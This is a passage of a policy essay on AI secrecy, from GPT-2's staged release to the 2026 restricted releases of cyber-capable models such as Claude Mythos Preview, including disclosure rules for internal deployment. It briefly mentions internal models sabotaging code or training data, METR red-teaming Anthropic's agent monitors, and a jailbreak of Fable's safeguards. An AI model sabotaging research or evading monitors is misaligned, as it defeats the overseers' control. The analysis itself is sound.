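OpenAI first held back a model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 predicted the next word in a text, so it could continue almost any passage a user gave it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam. The company released a version with 117 million parameters and withheld the larger ones, along with the training data and code.

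OpenAI was worried about malicious users. Nothing in its GPT-2 announcement suggested that it was trying to keep the model from companies that might exploit workers or customers.

In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two largest versions with chosen partners in AI and security. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes how the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

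OpenAI never claimed it could keep GPT-2 secret for long. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. By May it thought many groups could already train a model similar to its 345-million-parameter version, which made it more willing to release that version.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to reproduce the full GPT-2 and then decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI. In August, about six months after OpenAI began withholding the model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own reproduction. OpenAI released the full model in November. Leahy's restraint did not stop others from publishing, much as Szilard's had not stopped Joliot.

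Researchers disagreed at the time about whether those months were worth having. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* objected to the break with open source, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI had been wrong.

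GPT-2 looks harmless compared with later models, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February 2019. A staged release that ends within a year seems a reasonable way to find out. OpenAI's later practice was closer to secrecy with no end date, which is harder to justify.

### Money, and the GPT-4 report

OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. Its non-profit has raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In March 2019, a month after withholding GPT-2, OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money and would cap their profits.

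OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

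A reader can't tell whether OpenAI left out a given detail for commercial or safety reasons. Knowing the model's size would not help a spammer much, but it could help a competitor. There is still a safety argument for withholding it, because a competitor might use such details to build a dangerous model. But this makes the commercial and safety reasons almost impossible to separate, since both depend on keeping other developers behind. OpenAI would also choose the people who advised it on how to weigh these reasons.

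### Open weights as a protection

Meta, by contrast, announced a language model called Llama in February 2023 and offered its weights to approved researchers and officials. The weights leaked a week later, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China also released open-weight models, and OpenAI later did so with gpt-oss.

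Many supporters of open weights share the fear of corporate power that led to OpenAI's founding, and they think secrecy adds to that power. A researcher who has the weights can run tests without asking the developer. A hospital or a small firm can retrain the model for its own work and keep its data on its own computers. Competing companies can also offer the same model, so none of them can easily charge much more than it costs to run.

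The evidence for the effect on prices is good. Björkegren cites two papers which found that open-weight models cost customers 70 to 90 per cent less than closed models of equivalent ability. One of the papers also found that customers in an online marketplace moved between open and closed models as prices and abilities changed, as they would if the two were competing.

Björkegren also looked for signs of what investors expect. He compared long-term US bond yields within 15 trading days of 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed. In the simplest version of his analysis, yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. Investors may have expected the gains from open and closed models to go to different people, but he stresses that many other explanations are possible and that the sample is small.

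Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders still can't check what the model learned from. Open-weight models have also tended to lag behind the best closed ones, so the models that give a company the greatest advantage are often the ones outsiders can inspect least.

### Replies to the case for openness

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps its model closed can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't do any of this once people can run copies on their own computers.

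Releasing weights is also irreversible. Software makers can send out a patch and hope that users install it, but an attacker with a copy of an open model will keep the old version. Meta restricted access to Llama, but after a week it could no longer retrieve the model. Irreversibility is a strong reason to be cautious about a new and more dangerous model, but a weak reason to withhold one that others have already matched.

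Commercial interest complicates the case for both secrecy and openness. Björkegren reports that some observers noticed companies becoming secretive just as their models became profitable. But a company can also have selfish reasons for openness. If it earns its money from advertising, it may lose little by giving away a product its rivals need to sell, and it can stop giving the product away when doing so no longer benefits it.

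The case for openness is strongest against a monopoly and weaker against harmful uses that any firm might adopt, because open weights make the technology cheaper for all of them. Clearview, for example, built its business on published research and public photographs. People who fear one dominant AI company have good reason to want open weights, but anyone worried about what thousands of employers, insurers or debt collectors might do with AI will also want laws on its use.

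### Why companies use models internally

Few people would object to the six months OpenAI spent testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Using a model only inside the company becomes more worrying when the model can do a significant part of the work of building its successor.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, focus on models that do privileged work such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety tests. They include publicly available models, because these may be far more dangerous with access to the company's own systems. A model that was faulty or had been tampered with could put weaknesses into code, distort safety research or corrupt the next model's training data, and customers would not see the problem until later, if at all.

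Internal use can also hide a commercial advantage. Anthropic reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release. The figure is hard to check, but even a much smaller gain could matter if it helped the company build a better model sooner and then use that model to speed up its research again.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. One explained why a company might prefer research to sales. He guessed that $100,000 of computing power could do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company with limited computing power would then lose money by renting it to customers for much less than $1 million.

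### What researchers expected

Twenty of the researchers clearly answered whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. The paper's summary reports a higher share, with 17 of all 25 researchers expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves, but this may include people who expected only partial restrictions.

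Their reasons were mostly commercial. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in twelve interviews and limited computing power in ten, while security or stopping the technology from spreading came up in only six.

The main argument on the other side was also about money. A start-up founder said AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue to get it. Speakers in three interviews questioned whether companies could keep their lead secret when employees change jobs, spies steal information and other laboratories make the same discoveries.

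A company may be able to earn revenue from a powerful model while keeping it secret. One researcher expected companies to train such a model, keep it in-house, and sell cheaper models *distilled* from it, which are trained to imitate its answers. Customers would then have a poor idea of what the company could do, because they would see only the weaker models.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through personal contacts, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion in the field. The reasons respondents gave are more useful. They support Daniel Kokotajlo's expectation, in his April 2025 case against secret training, that the gap between building a capability and announcing it would grow. They also suggest that the need for revenue will limit the gap, at least for companies that depend on investors.

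### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, and how much of the company's computing power they use
- **Use:** which tasks they do, and how long they work without human direction
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors them, and how it has tested the monitoring
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what happens after an incident

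Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the sensitive details. Companies that can't provide everything would start with the behaviours they watch for, the gap between their internal and public models, their safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

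Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure could speed up a race. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. The researchers would therefore give such figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements when a public summary would reveal too much.

Kokotajlo thinks companies would race about as hard with or without disclosure. He is probably right about general claims of progress, since companies already assume their rivals are building better models. But a precise figure for computing power could change their plans. A description of how a company monitors its models is much less likely to change them, although it could help someone evade the monitoring.

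The compromise is less satisfying for someone worried about corporate power. The four priorities leave out the share of computing power used internally and the list of people with access, which would show how much of an advantage a company was building and who controlled it. Companies would also decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure became clearer.

### The rules so far

California and New York have passed laws that cover internal use, and the EU has a voluntary code that helps companies comply with its AI Act.

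| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it requires on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state confidential summaries every quarter |
| EU code of practice | In use by companies that sign it | Reports on models describe how the company uses them, including to develop, oversee or test other models |
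| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers' safety frameworks cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the state receives confidential quarterly summaries |

California also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

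These rules make it harder for a company to keep every internal danger secret from the government. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models companies must disclose. The rules also mainly cover catastrophes and serious accidents, so a company could follow all of them and still use a secret model to get far ahead of its competitors.

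### Who checks the reports

A company can understate a risk if nobody else can examine its models. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a record that regulators can use against them later. This seems too optimistic, because a written record is useful only if someone eventually finds out what happened. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but its signature did little to expose the ones it had.

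Outside testers have already found problems that companies missed. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn about a model long before it appears in a quarterly report. But both pledges are voluntary, and if confidentiality terms prevent the evaluators from publishing what they find, the public will still have to rely on the company's account.

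Companies may also avoid looking too closely at their own practices if they would have to publish bad results, a concern of METR's that Charnock and colleagues cite. Confidential reviews reduce that problem, but the public learns less from them.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people want the government to decide which AI research stays secret. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether American law would allow a system modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Government agencies could classify dangerous research even if the researchers had never worked for the government, and publishing it would bring penalties like those for revealing other classified information. Mark and Scher call this a sound policy but do not say it should take priority over others.

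The main legal obstacle to banning the publication of research is the First Amendment. Such a ban would be a *prior restraint*, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be difficult for a paper on a more efficient way to train AI, because any danger might depend on what several other people did with the method years later.

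Mark and Scher think the government could more easily restrict the release of models. They expect courts to treat a model's algorithms as protected speech but probably not its weights. A licensing system could require companies to show that a model was safe before they trained it, sold access to it or released its weights. Congress would have to pass a new law, and agencies might struggle to write rules as quickly as the technology changed.

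Licensing would also protect against corporate exploitation better than secrecy would. A company would still have access to its own classified research, which a secrecy order could keep from smaller competitors, academic critics and the public. Atomic secrecy after 1946 left a few contractors far ahead even under government ownership. AI companies already own their models and much of the computing power they need, so secrecy would probably help the largest of them unless it came with limits on what they could do.

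## Claude Mythos Preview and the restricted releases of 2026

A licensing law would let a government decide who may use a powerful AI model. In April 2026 Anthropic made that decision itself for Claude Mythos Preview, its general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. By the end of June the US government was choosing some of the recipients of such models.

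### The leak and the launch

Some information about the model got out early, in March, when a security lapse exposed draft material in a publicly readable database and Fortune reported that the model existed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

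Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

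Simon Willison, an independent software developer, looked up OpenBSD's repair in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) also quotes Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When both models tried to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

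Anthropic could not publish most of the flaws as evidence, because attackers would have used them. For many, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text is the same. The hash gives the company a dated claim to a discovery, as journals would have given physicists under Szilard's 1939 plan. Until Anthropic publishes the document, readers have to take its word that the flaw is real.

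### Time for defenders

Anthropic feared that some other developers would release similar models without safeguards against misuse, and it wanted defenders to find and patch flaws first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) estimated that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which would end the defenders' head start between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

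Anthropic was worried about hackers, including hostile states, and its solution relied on trusting some of the world's largest companies. Anyone worried about corporate exploitation would ask what those companies, and Anthropic itself, could do with the head start.

Anthropic handled the flaws through coordinated disclosure, normally with a 90-day deadline. There was no such deadline for widening access to the model, and nobody outside the company could impose one. Anthropic chose the first recipients itself, though it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

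Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified, partly because of what open-source developers were saying. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said that the AI-generated security reports he received months earlier were obviously wrong or low quality. He said that this had changed a month before he spoke, and that open-source projects were now getting good reports of real flaws. His experience supports Anthropic's claim that time was short. It also suggests that other people's AI tools were already finding real flaws, which makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional.

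### Outsiders in, a government agency out

A few people in a private online chat group reportedly used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group got in partly through this person's access. They were still using the model when the report appeared two weeks later. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, they used it to build simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems.

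No attack is known to have resulted from this, and the reports give no indication that the group copied the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access, whereas Meta could not recall Llama after its weights leaked. But the restrictions failed to keep out people who apparently wanted little more than to try the model, so they might not have kept out a foreign intelligence service either.

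David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in, which was a guess. His reasoning about numbers is sound, and Szilard faced a similar problem with his laboratories. If each of 50 organisations independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping outsiders away, the chance that all of them do is about 60 per cent. With 200 organisations, it is about 13 per cent.

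Anthropic had not given the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical American systems, access to Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report relayed by Tech Brew. The NSA, which collects security flaws for spying as well as for defence, was reportedly already using it. This is a strange result for a programme meant to put defenders first. Anthropic had not published a full list of recipients, so outsiders could not tell who else lacked access or why.

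### More than 10,000 serious flaws

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported the first results. In about a month, around 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

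Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Here the work got stuck soon after discovery:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, at any level of severity | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
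| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone checked them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. First, most of the 90-day period still lay ahead. Second, Anthropic had probably missed some patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Third, it admitted that the model was adding work to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

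On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, sectors largely missing from the original group. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The expansion filled gaps in the programme's coverage but also added possible sources of a leak.

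### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Anthropic's explanation that it was still early became weaker as the months passed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the public ledger in which Anthropic records what its open-source scans find. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two of his counts:

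| Anthropic's open-source ledger | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Anthropic thus added almost 12,000 findings in eight weeks and recorded only 15 more fixes. Garrity called the result a "staggering failure".

The 217 fixes amount to about 0.6 per cent of all the findings, but nobody had checked most of those findings or told a maintainer about them. A fairer comparison counts only the flaws maintainers knew about. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 4,866 flaws in the ledger had reached maintainers and remained unfixed. On those figures, maintainers had fixed only about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

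Garrity's other research suggests that the ledger misses some fixes. He found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in public catalogues and project records, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. A catalogue entry does not prove that a flaw was fixed, but the gap is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the ledger undercounts fixes. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time.

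The rise in duplicates may be more worrying. Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find and fix the same flaw. If that explains many of the duplicates, independent rediscovery is common. But some may instead be repeat reports from Anthropic's own scans.

Human checking was one bottleneck. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It launched a tool that lets open-source maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding. Garrity objects that this shifts the work onto the volunteers Glasswing had promised to help.

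Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still needed a decision. Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of the findings people have checked are real. One project is too small a sample to disprove that, but Stenberg's results show how much work unchecked reports can create. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's questions when his article appeared.

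The partners' own software is a much larger part of the programme. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations, and developers had released more than 9,300 patches.

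That is roughly one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws. The true repair rate may be higher, because one patch can fix several flaws. Anthropic thinks the real number of discoveries is at least five times larger, since most partners did not supply figures. This estimate extrapolates from a small survey, and outsiders cannot check it.

Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than volunteers can respond to outside reports. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than Anthropic's open-source ledger lists as fixed. In May, Anthropic said that business customers had used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. For many defenders, having enough staff to write and test patches may therefore matter more than early access to the best model.

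Finding flaws faster than people can repair them also creates a secret to protect. A thief who stole Anthropic's or a partner's records of unpatched flaws could do serious harm, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's tools.

### Who gained

Anthropic got a great deal of publicity. Sam Altman called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI was a direct competitor and released its own restricted cybersecurity model about a week after Anthropic did. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, who had less commercial reason to complain, called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models did. He thought the patch figures were suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it without releasing the details.

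Anthropic answered that it could not describe flaws before users had installed the patches, and promised to publish more once they had. It also pointed to tests by outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. This result makes Schneier's flat denial hard to accept. His complaint about missing evidence is stronger, because independent researchers could not run the model and compare it with others.

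The programme was also a way to find customers. Once their credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million *tokens* (pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. They could buy access directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Mythos Preview was as useful as Anthropic claimed, these three companies had two advantages over smaller cloud providers outside the programme, because they could secure their own software early and had a new product to sell to other participants. Joyent had complained of a similar disadvantage during the Meltdown and Spectre embargo.

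In August Anthropic put a successor, Claude Mythos 5, into Claude Security for its business customers. Anthropic also said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was working with security companies to build the model into their products. Customers of such products don't instruct the model directly. The software runs it on a fixed task and returns only the result, such as a suggested patch, so customers cannot ask for an exploit. This is a clever form of controlled disclosure, because it shares the model's benefits more widely than the model itself. It also suits Anthropic's business well, since customers must keep paying for results they cannot produce themselves.

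At the same time, the company announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits help projects that could not otherwise afford the model, but projects can spend them only with Anthropic. Stenberg's experience suggests that some projects need people to assess reports at least as much as they need more scanning.

Partners also wanted protection from one another and from attackers. Juby Babu of Reuters writes that they sought assurances before sharing sensitive findings, and that Anthropic put confidentiality terms in their agreements. Anthropic later let partners share their findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure. The original terms were understandable, but they could have kept a useful warning inside a group of large companies.

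The problem is that the same company judged how dangerous the model was, chose who could have it and set the price. None of this shows that Anthropic invented the danger to make money, since a company can sincerely fear misuse and also profit from being the only supplier of the remedy.

Anthropic widened access over time. In October it made Glasswing part of a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work. The middle level allows authorised test attacks and is open only to organisations. The highest level has the fewest restrictions and covers tests on systems such as power grids and flight control. Existing Glasswing members move into this level, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

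### The June directive

The government had already shown that it could overrule Anthropic's choices. In June the company released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards to block dangerous cyber work, while Mythos 5 went to trusted users without some of those safeguards. Within days, on 12 June, the government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

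The directive did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and said AI developers and their customers would have to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

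Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

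Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and a former head of security at Facebook, agreed. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He said almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis. The government did not publish its evidence, so the public could not assess its case.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. That is reasonable, but an organisation left out of Glasswing could have demanded much the same of Anthropic, which had not published a full list of recipients.

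The government was also a questionable judge because it was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about military uses of AI. President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing. Yet Babu reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government while it worked to replace Anthropic as a supplier. There is no public proof that the dispute influenced the June order, but a government that decides who may receive a model can use that power against a company it dislikes.

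On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The suspension of the two models lasted almost three weeks in all.

### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day the government partly lifted its order. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the model to about 20 customers whom officials had approved. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI did not name the customers. OpenAI said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it had not reached the company's threshold for serious risk. The company expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

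Altman did not object to extensive testing, but he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI warned that permanent limits of this kind would keep useful tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems.

Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not yet worked out the details. OpenAI had just seen the government cut off a competitor's models, so it may not have felt entirely free to refuse.

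Anthropic's warnings helped bring this about. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and basically told officials that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks thought the warning had some truth to it but had made everyone very worried. By telling the government about the danger, Anthropic gave officials a reason to take over decisions the company had been making alone.

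The government could weigh risks to people who were not Anthropic's customers, which is an advantage over leaving the choice to the company. But it did not publish the criteria for approving OpenAI's customers either. A business that was not on the list had no obvious way to apply or appeal, while the approved companies could start using the model before their competitors.

### Google's turn

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to vetted defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders and Google's own teams received a version without the usual restrictions on cyber work. Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary scheme. It planned to give access next to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, but gave no date.

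The defenders belonged to Fairwind, a programme that Google had started on 2 September. It had more than 650 partners by Google's count, according to Inc. Russia. Fairwind began with far more partners than Glasswing had, which makes it less exclusive but harder to police. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that partners may not resell or share their access.

Google reported that Argon had found a critical flaw that exposed patients' personal data in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. The company did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Google was also benefiting from the model in ways unrelated to defence, while competitors could not yet buy it. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon, and its suggestions had freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in the company's data centres.

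Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, points out that restricted access protects a company's competitive advantage as well as the public, and that independent researchers can verify little about a model they cannot use. It compares the new pattern to weapons sales restricted to authorised buyers and to the phased testing of medicines. The comparison with medicines is too favourable to the AI companies, because a drug company does not usually decide for itself when its product has passed.

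### How long the head start might last

Less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Google reported that Argon scored level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 on a test of repairing security flaws. The test does not measure attack, so it does not prove that any of the three had matched Mythos Preview as a hacking tool, but the result suggests that Anthropic was right to expect competition soon.

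Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are a greater problem for defenders. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that these models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that lag is counted from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026. A general estimate may not hold for one unusually capable model, and the lag may have begun earlier, since Anthropic had the model for some time before announcing it. But if the estimate is roughly right, defenders' head start had ended by about the time of Garrity's November count, when maintainers still had almost 4,900 reported flaws to fix.

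## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. EternalBlue represents software flaws and GPT-2 represents OpenAI, because neither is still secret.

| Case | Who held the secret | Kept from | How long | How it ended | Who profited | Did anyone use the delay to prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, 1939 | Szilard and American colleagues | Germany | Weeks | French physicists published | No firm | Hardly |
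| Atomic technology, from 1942 | US government | Other states, private owners | 12 years for civilian reactors | Congress let companies in | General Electric, Westinghouse | Partly, with laws on ownership and patents |
| Automatic factory, 1949 | Wiener | General Electric | No visible delay | Others automated machine tools | Firms that automated | No |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | Soviet government | Treaty members, its own public | About 20 years | Defectors, then Yeltsin's admission | Weapons scientists, through funding | No, the programme grew |
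| Face search, from 2011 | Google and Facebook | Everyone else | About six years | Clearview built its own | Clearview | Hardly |
| EternalBlue, until 2017 | US National Security Agency | Microsoft and its users | More than five years | Thieves published it | The agency, through intelligence | Only after the theft |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Possible misusers | About nine months | Others reproduced it, then OpenAI released it | No clear winner | Partly, by studying misuse |
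| Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Anthropic | The general public | Still restricted | Has not ended, but access has widened | Anthropic and its partners | Yes, mainly large firms |

The table can include only secrets that came out. If someone discovered a dangerous technology and never told anyone, secrecy may have worked, but historians would not know about the case. The cases therefore probably make secrecy look less effective than it is.

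Longer secrecy did not lead to better preparation in these cases. The Soviet programme and EternalBlue stayed secret for years, but almost nobody who could have protected the public knew about them. The chip makers kept Meltdown and Spectre secret for only seven months, and engineers at the largest firms spent that time writing fixes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and the release of its largest version, which was long enough to study misuse but not to pass a law.

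Even a failed attempt at secrecy can gain some time. MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project, though the delay may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

Secrecy changed which firms profited more often than it stopped firms from profiting. When the holder of a secret shared it with selected companies, such as the reactor builders and the big cloud providers, those companies got a head start. When Google and Facebook withheld face search, a less cautious outsider took the market.

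### Who has to wait longest

Commey models how long different groups must wait when a developer withholds an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the model, imitate it through a hosted service or use a foreign alternative. Defenders with little money often have none of these options, so withholding the model can delay them more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

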